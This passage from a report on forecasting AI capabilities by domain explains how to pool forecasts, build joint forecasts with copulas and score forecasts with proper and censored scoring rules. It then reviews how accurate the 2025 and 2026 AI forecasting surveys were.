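| Average each domain, then multiply | 25% | 50% | 25% |

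Both procedures give each domain a 50% chance, but they disagree about the chance that both arrive. Someone who doesn't know which forecaster to trust should answer 41%. The optimist gave freeway driving nine times the probability that the pessimist did, so if it arrives, the optimist's weight should rise from 50% to 90%. The chance of snow driving would then rise from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The two domains are linked for an observer, even though neither forecaster thinks they are, because whoever is right about one is probably right about the other. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, credit Howard Raiffa with proving that a linear pool implies this change in the weights.

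In general, suppose two people with weights v and 1 − v give one domain the probabilities a₁ and a₂, give another b₁ and b₂, and treat the domains as independent. Their linear pool puts the chance of both arrivals above the product of the pooled probabilities by

v(1 − v)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

which here is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the optimist about one domain is the pessimist about the other, the result is negative, and the pool makes the two arrivals less likely to happen together. The pool keeps the domains independent only if one person has all the weight or the two people agree about at least one domain. Linear pooling therefore doesn't generally preserve independence, a result that was already known when Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the field.

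Some theorists see this as a fault. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group which abandons a shared judgement of independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This can happen to a group that uses both figures in the table. It might sell for 25 cents a bet that pays $1 if both capabilities arrive, then buy it back for 41 cents. But a group that uses the pooled joint forecast for every bet has consistent prices, and no set of bets at those prices can guarantee it a loss.

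A logarithmic pool of the two joint forecasts would give 25%, because it keeps two events independent when everyone agrees that they are. But *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) shows that the pool can lose this property when a third event depends on both. A logarithmic pool also makes the forecast for one domain depend on how finely someone divides the others. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people agree on a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. A logarithmic pool over the three possibilities raises the chance of no rain to just over 51%.

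Linear pools avoid this problem. Pennock and Wellman explain that, among methods that leave unanimous forecasts unchanged, only linear pools give an event the same probability whether we pool whole joint forecasts or just the forecasts for that event.

### Building a joint forecast from separate ones

Often nobody has given a joint forecast, perhaps because roboticists forecast the robots and novelists forecast the novels. The usual tool in such cases is a copula, a function C that joins the separate forecasts into a joint one:

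F(t₁, …, tₙ) = C(F₁(t₁), …, Fₙ(tₙ)).

Any copula leaves the separate forecasts unchanged and keeps the answer within the Fréchet bounds. The most familiar kind, the Gaussian copula, takes its pattern of dependence from correlated bell curves. A forecaster can apply it by simulation:

1. Pool people's forecasts for each domain, to get one cumulative curve per domain.
2. Choose a correlation for each pair of domains.
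3. Draw one random number for each domain from bell curves with those correlations.
4. Convert each number into a percentile, so that an average draw becomes the 50th.
5. Read off the date at which the domain's curve reaches that percentile. If the curve never gets that high, the capability never arrives in this simulated future.
6. Repeat this thousands of times, and count the futures in which the milestone has happened by each date.

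Answers to conditional questions can supply the correlations. The imaginary forecaster in the sample questionnaire gave freeway driving a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, snow driving a 40% chance, and both a 35% chance. These figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.5.

A common-factor model avoids choosing a separate correlation for every pair by assuming that one shared influence, such as investment in AI, accounts for all the dependence. The random number for domain i is then

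zᵢ = aᵢM + √(1 − aᵢ²) × eᵢ,

where M is the shared influence, eᵢ is luck specific to the domain, and both come from standard bell curves. Low values of zᵢ mean early arrival. For ten domains, the forecaster has to choose only the ten values of aᵢ, which measure how strongly each domain responds to the shared influence. The correlation between domains i and j is aᵢ × aⱼ.

In the earlier example, where ten domains each have a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, the correlation makes a large difference.

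| Correlation between domains | Chance that all ten have arrived |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |

The middle figure is exactly 1 in 11. At a correlation of 0.5, M and eᵢ have equal weight, so a domain has arrived if eᵢ is less than −M. All ten have arrived if −M is larger than every eᵢ. Since −M and the ten eᵢ are 11 random numbers drawn from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the largest. By the same reasoning, every number of arrivals from none to ten is equally likely.

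Choosing the correlation is mostly a matter of judgement, because correlated benchmark scores don't establish how strongly arrival dates depend on each other. A careful forecaster would show the results for several values. The shape of the copula is another assumption. At a correlation of 0.5, if capabilities in two domains each have a 50% chance of arriving by some date, the arrival of one raises the other's chance to 67%. If each has only a 1% chance of arriving by a very early date, the arrival of one raises the other's chance to just 13%. That is much too low for a forecaster who thinks only a general breakthrough could bring either capability so soon, since the same breakthrough would probably bring both. They could add the breakthrough as a separate scenario.

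The simulation can also produce impossible timetables, such as one in which AI can drive on snowy freeways before it can drive on freeways at all. To prevent this, the forecaster can simulate the date for freeways and add a non-negative delay to get the date for snowy freeways.

Finally, the correlation has to reflect disagreement between people as well as links between the domains. The optimist and the pessimist both thought that freeway and snow driving were independent, so a modeller who asked them for the correlation would enter zero and get a 25% chance of both from their pooled 50% forecasts. A Gaussian copula needs a correlation of 0.84 to reproduce the 41% chance from the same pooled forecasts.

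### When majority views go round in a circle

People who want only the order of arrival might vote on each pair of domains. This can fail even when every voter is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in 1785. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara give these dates for three capabilities.

| | Best-selling novel | Driving in snow | Laundry in an unfamiliar house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
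| Ben | 2045 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Cara | 2033 | 2034 | 2030 |
| Median | 2033 | 2030 | 2031 |

Ana and Cara expect the novel before snow driving. Ana and Ben expect snow driving before laundry. Ben and Cara expect laundry before the novel. Each of these orderings has a two-to-one majority, but no timetable can satisfy all three.

Sorting the capabilities by median date always produces an order. Here the order is snow driving, laundry, novel, although a majority expects the novel before snow driving. A median depends only on the middle date, so Ben's very late date for the novel affects the result no more than 2034 would.

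A linear pool of the three joint forecasts is consistent, but it gives each person's order a one-third chance, so no order is most likely. Each capability still has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the next one in the circle. A report should therefore give the probabilities of complete orders, or of each capability arriving first, rather than build a timetable from the likelier result in each pair.

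### Choosing weights for the domains

A headline forecast such as "half of all work by 2032" depends on how heavily each domain is weighted. The table shows a hypothetical set of forecasts with three ways of weighting the domains in the weighted-share milestone described earlier.

| Domain | Chance of arrival by 2032 | Weight by hours worked | Weight by wages | Weight by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
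| Physical and care work | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Office work | 70% | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| Software | 90% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Finding security flaws | 95% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 60% |
| **Expected share by 2032** | | **41%** | **53%** | **83%** |

The forecasts are the same in every column, but AI is expected to do less than half of the work by 2032 if we count hours and more than half if we count wages.

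Weighting domains by hours worked suits questions about how many people's jobs will change, though official figures leave out unpaid work such as caring for relatives. Wages are closer to economic value, but they change as AI improves. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping's share of all wages will shrink, and an index based on current wages would give less and less weight to work AI already does well. One LEAP panellist made the related point that an economic bottleneck matters more as productivity rises everywhere else. Fixing the weights at, say, 2026 wages keeps the index stable, but those weights will gradually stop matching the actual economy.

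Weights based on risk are the most subjective, because someone has to judge how much harm each capability could do. When forecasting risk, the date when the first capability arrives may also be a better summary than any average.

Weighting scores equally is also a choice. One of LEAP's questions asks for the mean score of the best AI models on a set of benchmarks, with separate scores for a coding test, a reasoning test and two parts of FrontierMath, one harder than the other. If the four scores count equally, mathematics makes up half of the total. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the forecasts, so that they can't choose weights that produce a striking headline.

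The expected share is the same whether we combine forecasts across people or across domains first, as long as both steps use averages. The order matters if one step uses a median, as LEAP's headline figures do. Suppose Ana gives two equally weighted domains chances of 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives both 10%. If we first take the median across people, we get 10% for each domain, so the expected share is 10%. If we first calculate each person's expected share, we get 50%, 50% and 10%, and the median is 50%.

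## How can forecasts be scored when only some domains have arrived?

Evaluators can score a list of forecasts before every capability has arrived. If a forecaster gave a capability a 90% chance of arriving by 2026 and it hasn't arrived by then, that counts against the forecast. The score has to include every domain and assess each forecast only up to the present date. It is much harder to score what forecasters know about how the domains depend on each other, because each capability arrives only once.

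### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how an obvious rule can go wrong. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores better. The probability of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, and forecasting that scores 0.72 on average. Forecasting 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards forecasts that are more extreme than what the forecaster believes.

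Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to do better than by reporting what they believe. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. The oldest example is the Brier score from 1950,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

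(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is p = q.

The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose Ana gives each of 20 events a 99.9% chance, Ben gives each an 80% chance, and 19 of them happen. Ana has the better total Brier score (1.0 against 1.4), but Ben has the better total logarithmic score (5.8 against 6.9) because Ana's one mistake adds 6.9 to her total.

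Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively. Organisers should therefore announce which rule they will use before anyone forecasts.

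### From probabilities to dates

An arrival date is one of many possible dates, so the Brier score needs extending. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) asks, for every date s, how well the forecaster predicted whether the capability would have arrived by then, and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1[T ≤ s])² ds.

Here F is the forecaster's cumulative curve, T is the actual arrival date, and 1[T ≤ s] equals 1 once the capability has arrived and 0 before. Gneiting and Raftery explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that the CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, which here are years. If someone names a single date, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 2030 for an arrival in 2034 scores four years.

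The CRPS also gives credit for near misses, which the logarithmic score doesn't. Suppose a capability arrives in year two, and two forecasters had each given that year a 30% probability. The first put the remaining 70% on year three, and the second put it on year ten. Their logarithmic scores are the same, because that score depends only on the probability given to what happened. The first forecaster gets a better CRPS because year three is closer to year two.

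Forecasts of AI capabilities often leave some probability for "never", which the plain CRPS can't handle. If a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and the capability arrives, the forecast's cumulative probability stays 10 points below the outcome forever, so the score is infinite. Scoring forecasts only up to a cut-off date keeps the score finite and also makes it possible to score domains where nothing has arrived.

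### Domains that are still waiting

Statisticians call an arrival that hasn't happened by the time of scoring a censored outcome, because they know only that its date is later than the cut-off. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still healthy when a study ends. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose applying the same cut-off to the forecast and to the outcome before scoring them. For the CRPS, this means adding up the Brier scores only as far as the cut-off date c:

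∫ (F(s) − 1[T ≤ s])² ds, from the start date to c.

This is a case of the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011) for forecasts where some outcomes matter more than others. Its weight is 1 for dates up to the cut-off and 0 afterwards, and the score remains proper.

With yearly forecasts, the integral becomes a short sum. Suppose we score two domains at the end of year three. One capability arrived in year two and the other hasn't.

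| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain: chance of arrival by then | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Had it arrived? | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Second domain: chance of arrival by then | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Had it arrived? | No | No | No | |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The forecaster's total is 0.54, compared with 1.5 for someone who gave 50% in every box. The second domain's lower score doesn't show that the forecaster understood it better, since some questions are easier than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same questions.

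A common way to adjust for difficulty is a skill score, which expresses a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Subtracting the reference forecast's score avoids this problem, because forecasters can't change the amount subtracted.

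The logarithmic score has a censored version too. If f is the forecaster's density (the slope of the curve F), the score is

−ln f(T) if the capability has arrived, and −ln(1 − F(c)) if it hasn't.

The survival probability, 1 − F(c), is the chance the forecaster gave that the capability would not have arrived by the cut-off. With yearly forecasts, the density is replaced by the probability the forecaster gave to the year in which the capability arrived. The forecaster in the table gave the first capability a 0.5 − 0.2 = 30% chance of arriving in year two, which scores 1.20, and the second a 60% chance of not arriving by year three, which scores 0.51.

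An estimate can replace a missing arrival date only if it doesn't come from the forecast being scored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) describes scores whose weights depend on the true distribution of arrival times. Nobody knows that distribution in practice, and one shortcut is to use each forecaster's own predicted distribution instead. Jonkers and colleagues tested this shortcut in simulations with five competing forecasts, one of which was exactly right. Several of the shortcut scores ranked the correct forecast second, and in one setting some ranked it last. The scores that treated every forecast alike always ranked it first.

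The reason a domain stops being tracked can also bias the score. A cut-off fixed in advance, such as 31 December 2030, avoids this bias. But if the owners of a benchmark stop running it because models are close to solving it, the domain drops out just before the capability would have arrived, and the score favours people who forecast a late arrival.

No score can test beliefs about dates after the cut-off. Suppose two forecasters agree on every year through 2030, but one expects the remaining capabilities to arrive in 2032 and the other thinks they never will. Any scoring rule will give them the same score at the end of 2030, and only a later round of scoring can distinguish between them.

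### Scoring what forecasters know about dependence

Scoring each domain separately doesn't reward forecasters for knowing which capabilities tend to arrive together. Suppose Ana and Ben each give two capabilities a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Ana thinks the arrivals are independent, so she gives a 25% chance that both arrive. Ben gives a 45% chance that both arrive and a 45% chance that neither does. Their Brier scores will be identical whatever happens, because the only forecasts scored are the 50% ones for each capability.

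A joint score uses the whole forecast. The table compares three such scores with the Brier score, and lower is better in every row.

| Score | Forecaster | Both or neither arrive | Only one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, added over the two domains | Ana or Ben | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Joint logarithmic | Ana | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| | Ben | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Energy | Ana | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| | Ben | 0.36 | 0.59 |
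| Variogram | Ana | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Ben | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The joint logarithmic score is the negative natural log of the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that happened. If Ben's forecast is right, he will average 1.02 over many such pairs and Ana will average 1.39. Ben scores better on average if the two domains turn out the same way more than 73% of the time.

This score needs a probability, or a density, for the exact outcome. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that joint forecasts often consist of a limited number of simulated futures instead. Ten domains have 1,024 combinations of "arrived" and "not arrived", so none of the simulated futures may match what happened. In that case, the forecast gives the outcome a probability of zero and the score is infinite. A practical compromise is to score only the number of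 arrivals. If ten domains each have a 50% chance and all ten arrive, a forecaster who assumed independence scores 6.9, and one who assumed a correlation of 0.5 scores 2.4.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several domains and works directly with simulated futures:

ES = E‖X − t‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Here t is the actual timetable, X and X′ are two timetables drawn independently from the forecast, E is the average over such draws, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two timetables (the square root of the sum of the squared differences in years). The first term penalises timetables far from the actual one. The second corrects for the forecast's spread, so that forecasters don't gain by pretending to be certain. To allow for domains where AI capabilities haven't arrived yet, Jonkers and colleagues replace every date after the cut-off with the cut-off date, in both the forecast and the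 outcome.

The variogram score looks only at the gaps between domains. For each pair it takes

(|tᵢ − tⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the power p is often 0.5, and adds up the results. In the table, where 1 stands for "arrived" and 0 for "not arrived", this is simply a Brier score for whether the two domains turn out differently. It can't distinguish a forecaster who is sure that both capabilities will arrive from one who is sure that neither will. With dates, a timetable that is exactly ten years too early in every domain gets the same score as the correct one. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains. It recommends using several scores together.

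In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) simulated forecasts with known errors to test how well these scores detect mistakes, including mistakes about dependence. They made each error just large enough for the joint logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, with a 5% rate of false alarms. The other scores were far worse at detecting errors in the correlations.

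| Score | Detection rate for errors in correlations |
|---|---|
| Joint logarithmic | 80% |
| Variogram | 11% to 32% |
| Energy | 11% to 27% |
| CRPS, averaged over the variables | 8% to 9% |

The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as reliably as the logarithmic score does. Some of the simulations had over a hundred variables, so the two scores may do better with a list of ten domains.

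Marcotte and colleagues also modelled a company that must decide which solar power stations to run and how much electricity to promise. Removing the correlations from its forecast cut profits by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, but the CRPS did no better than chance. Adding the same amount to every forecast cut profits by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected that error, the energy score detected it 19% of the time, and the variogram score did no better than chance. Someone who publishes only one of these scores can therefore miss a costly mistake.

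An evaluator can also measure how much a forecaster's views on dependence improve a forecast's score. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, a 2026 paper on weather forecasting, keeps each variable's forecast spread, sets the correlations to zero, and scores the result again. An evaluator could do the same with a forecast of AI capabilities by shuffling the simulated dates separately within each domain. If the original scores better than the shuffled version, the forecaster's views on dependence helped.

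A list of ten domains provides only one joint outcome, which can't establish whether Ben or Ana was right. Letting forecasters revise their numbers helps a little. Suppose the first capability arrives. Ben should raise his forecast for the second to 0.45/0.5 = 90%, and Ana should leave hers at 50%. If the second then arrives, Ben's two logarithmic scores add up to 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80 and Ana's to 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, the same as their joint scores in the table. So ordinary scores for single domains can reward knowledge of dependence if forecasters update after each arrival, but they also reward following the news.

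### Scoring the order alone

Some forecasters may be willing to predict only the order in which capabilities will arrive. The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for a perfectly predicted order to −1 for a completely reversed one. Suppose a forecaster expected driverless taxis to arrive downtown first, then in the suburbs, then on freeways and finally in snow, but they reached the suburbs before downtown. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

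Missing arrivals are less of a problem when scoring the order of pairs, because a capability that has arrived must come before one that hasn't. Only pairs in which neither has arrived have to wait. If three of ten capabilities have arrived, 24 of the 45 pairs can already be scored. Pairs whose order follows from their definitions, such as freeways and snowy freeways, should be left out because nobody can get them wrong.

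Kendall's tau doesn't account for confidence, so someone who was 51% sure of each pair's order gets the same score as someone who was 99% sure. Medical statisticians use a similar measure, the C-index, which is based on the share of comparable pairs that a model orders correctly. *Position* (2025) urges them to stop aiming for high C-index values.

A forecaster could instead give a probability to every possible order and receive a logarithmic score, but ten domains have too many orders for this to be practical. The Plackett–Luce model needs only one positive number per domain, wᵢ. The chance that domain i comes first is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the numbers. The same rule then picks the second arrival from the remaining domains, and so on. Suppose the forecaster gives the suburbs 4, downtown 3, freeways 2 and snow 1. The probability of that order is

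4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 13%,

compared with 4% (one in 24) for a random guess. If only the suburbs and downtown have opened so far, the calculation stops after two steps, at 4/10 × 3/6 = 20%. The score is −ln of the result.

The model assumes that the relative chances of the remaining domains don't depend on which ones have already arrived. This means a forecaster can't use it to express the view that snow would be the obvious next step after an early success on freeways but not after one downtown.

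Neither measure accounts for dates or the gaps between them, so a timetable with the right order scores just as well even if every date is 50 years too early. Scores for order are therefore useful alongside scores for dates but can't replace them.

### Ten domains are not ten tests

If AI progresses faster than expected, capabilities will probably arrive early in many domains, and everyone who was optimistic will look good in all of them. Suppose Ana is more optimistic than Ben by the same amount in each of n domains, and the results in any two domains have a correlation of ρ. The variance of Ana's average lead over Ben is then the variance for one domain multiplied by

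(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the domains were independent, this would be 1/n. The n domains therefore provide as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten domains and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more domains hardly helps. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no number of them could count as more than two.

The correlation in this formula is between yes-or-no results, such as whether each capability has arrived by 2030. It is usually weaker than the correlation between arrival dates. In the Gaussian copula model described earlier, if domains have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, the correlation between their yes-or-no results is only one-third. The ten domains would then count as 2.5 independent ones.

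Fewer domains are needed to compare two forecasters if they disagree about the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose Ana is more optimistic than Ben in five domains and more pessimistic, by the same amount, in the other five. A general acceleration helps her score in the first five and hurts it equally in the rest, so the effects cancel. The effective number of domains becomes n/(1 − ρ), which is 20 for ten domains with a correlation of 0.5. We can therefore learn who understands the differences between domains long before we can learn who is right about the overall speed of AI.

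Forecasts for successive years in one domain overlap even more, because a single arrival date settles all of them. Ten domains with three yearly forecasts each therefore provide fewer than 30 independent tests. Metaculus partly allows for such overlaps in its tournaments by changing the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others. This stops one group of questions from dominating the ranking but doesn't add evidence.

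### Why scoring only the arrivals is misleading

Scoring forecasts only for capabilities that have arrived favours people who expect everything early. Suppose Ana gave each of ten capabilities a 90% chance of arriving by the cut-off date, Ben gave each a 30% chance, and three arrived. Ana would score better on those three, even though Ben's forecasts were more accurate across all ten.

| Domains scored | Ana's average Brier score | Ben's average Brier score |
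|---|---|---|
| The three that arrived | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| All ten | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Ben was right about the overall rate, yet he looks hopeless if we score only the arrivals.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the same problem with extreme events, such as financial crises, after which the press praises whoever predicted them. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was deliberately far too high every time. Over all the outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist one. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35. The best forecast came first again under proper weighted scores that emphasised high outcomes.

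*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted rather than by what happened. For example, an evaluator might take all the forecasts of about 70% and check whether about 70% of those capabilities arrived.

A milder form of the problem can affect questions that stay open for years. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. If each forecaster's score were averaged only over the days until the question resolved, people could gain by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later, because after an early landing the average would include only their high forecasts. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and counting a score of zero for each day after an early answer, so that each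 day's weight is fixed in advance.

### When a capability arrives and then goes away

A forecast of first arrival can't describe a service that opens and then closes, as Waymo's freeway service has done twice. The organisers have to decide beforehand whether to score the first arrival or the capability's availability in each year.

Suppose a service opens in year two and closes for good before the end of year three. Ana and Ben gave the same probabilities for its first arrival, but Ben thought it might not last.

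| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First arrival by the end of the year** | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Ana and Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| **Open at the end of the year** | No | Yes | No | |
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

Scoring first arrival gives Ben no credit for expecting the closure. Scoring availability gives him credit, but the score then depends on court orders, company budgets and the weather as well as technical progress. If the service had stayed open, Ana would have scored 0.33 on availability and Ben would have scored 0.76.

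First arrival is the better choice for a dangerous capability, because the first use may cause the harm. Availability is better for a city that plans to rely on driverless taxis. Organisers who have room for the extra questions should ask about both, since a forecaster may be good at predicting when engineers will succeed but poor at predicting whether a service will survive.

An availability question also needs a rule for years in which a service is open only part of the time. "Open on 31 December", "open on any day of the year" and "open on at least half the days" can give different answers. Choosing the rule beforehand matters most for people who, like Rodney Brooks, grade their own predictions, because readers can't tell a fair clarification from an excuse if the rule is chosen afterward.

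Requiring a service to last 12 months before it counts avoids most of these disputes but delays the scoring. If the arrival date is the last day of those 12 months, a service that has been open for seven months hasn't arrived yet. If it is the first day, nobody can say for another five months whether that service has arrived, so the cut-off for scoring has to be at least a year before the day someone calculates the scores.

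## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress by domain been?

Since 2016, AI has mostly reached milestones in writing, code and mathematics earlier than forecasters expected, but it has reached some milestones in games and robotics later. The largest errors were in mathematics. People who follow AI closely predicted scores close to the actual results on most benchmarks in 2025, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

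### Five benchmarks in 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the answers of the 421 people who remained after the data was filtered. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so they were far from a random sample. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much sooner than the AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047.

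| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
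| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code that the AI starts with, and 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecasts implied an average gain of 33 points, and the actual gain was 40. The largest forecast error was on Cybench. If the best score there rose steadily through the year, AI passed the forecast of 62% after about seven months, five months early. On SWE-bench Verified, AI hadn't reached the forecast score by the end of the year.

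Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they could make a model look dangerous. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training for the benchmark and that scores usually climb fast once they start to rise. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and can't fully explain why scores stopped at 81%.

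The forecast for FrontierMath was so accurate partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors largely cancelled in the combined figure. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same question to a much smaller group of 15 people, whose forecast of 65.7% was 25 points too high.

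A little over a third of AI Digest's respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the true score 70% of the time for Cybench, 87% for SWE-bench Verified and between those figures for the other benchmarks. So these respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well, but their ranges for revenue contained the answer only 58% of the time.

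The outcomes are less exact than they look because the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

### Revenue, danger and public concern

AI Digest's other questions were about the effects of AI and the risks that OpenAI saw in its own models.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
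| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk rating to medium? | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Will it raise its rating for models acting autonomously to medium? | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Will it raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
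| Will it raise its rating for persuasion to high? | Medium | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

About 40% of the error on revenue came from the questionnaire's outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

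Revenue depends on deployment as well as capability, so a forecaster can correctly predict what AI can do and still misjudge how much people will pay for it. The respondents also greatly overestimated public concern about AI. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, but OpenAI's rating contradicted this view.

### One forecaster's record

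Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey, although her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls herself "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

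For 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five domains. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Domain | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference: arguably done |
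| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |

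Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by 31 December, and it had completed three or four by mid-August. That is consistent with her forecasts, though she judges that AI is reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The order was more surprising, because AI arguably completed a mathematics task that she had given a 20% chance before it completed either the short film task or the birthday party task, both of which she had given 80%.

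The verdict on that mathematics task is debatable. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers. She counts the forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

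Her forecast for software was too low. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she thought this was clearly too cautious. By November the horizon was about a working week.

AI Digest ran another survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The final results won't be known until the year is over.

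### The 2022 tournament

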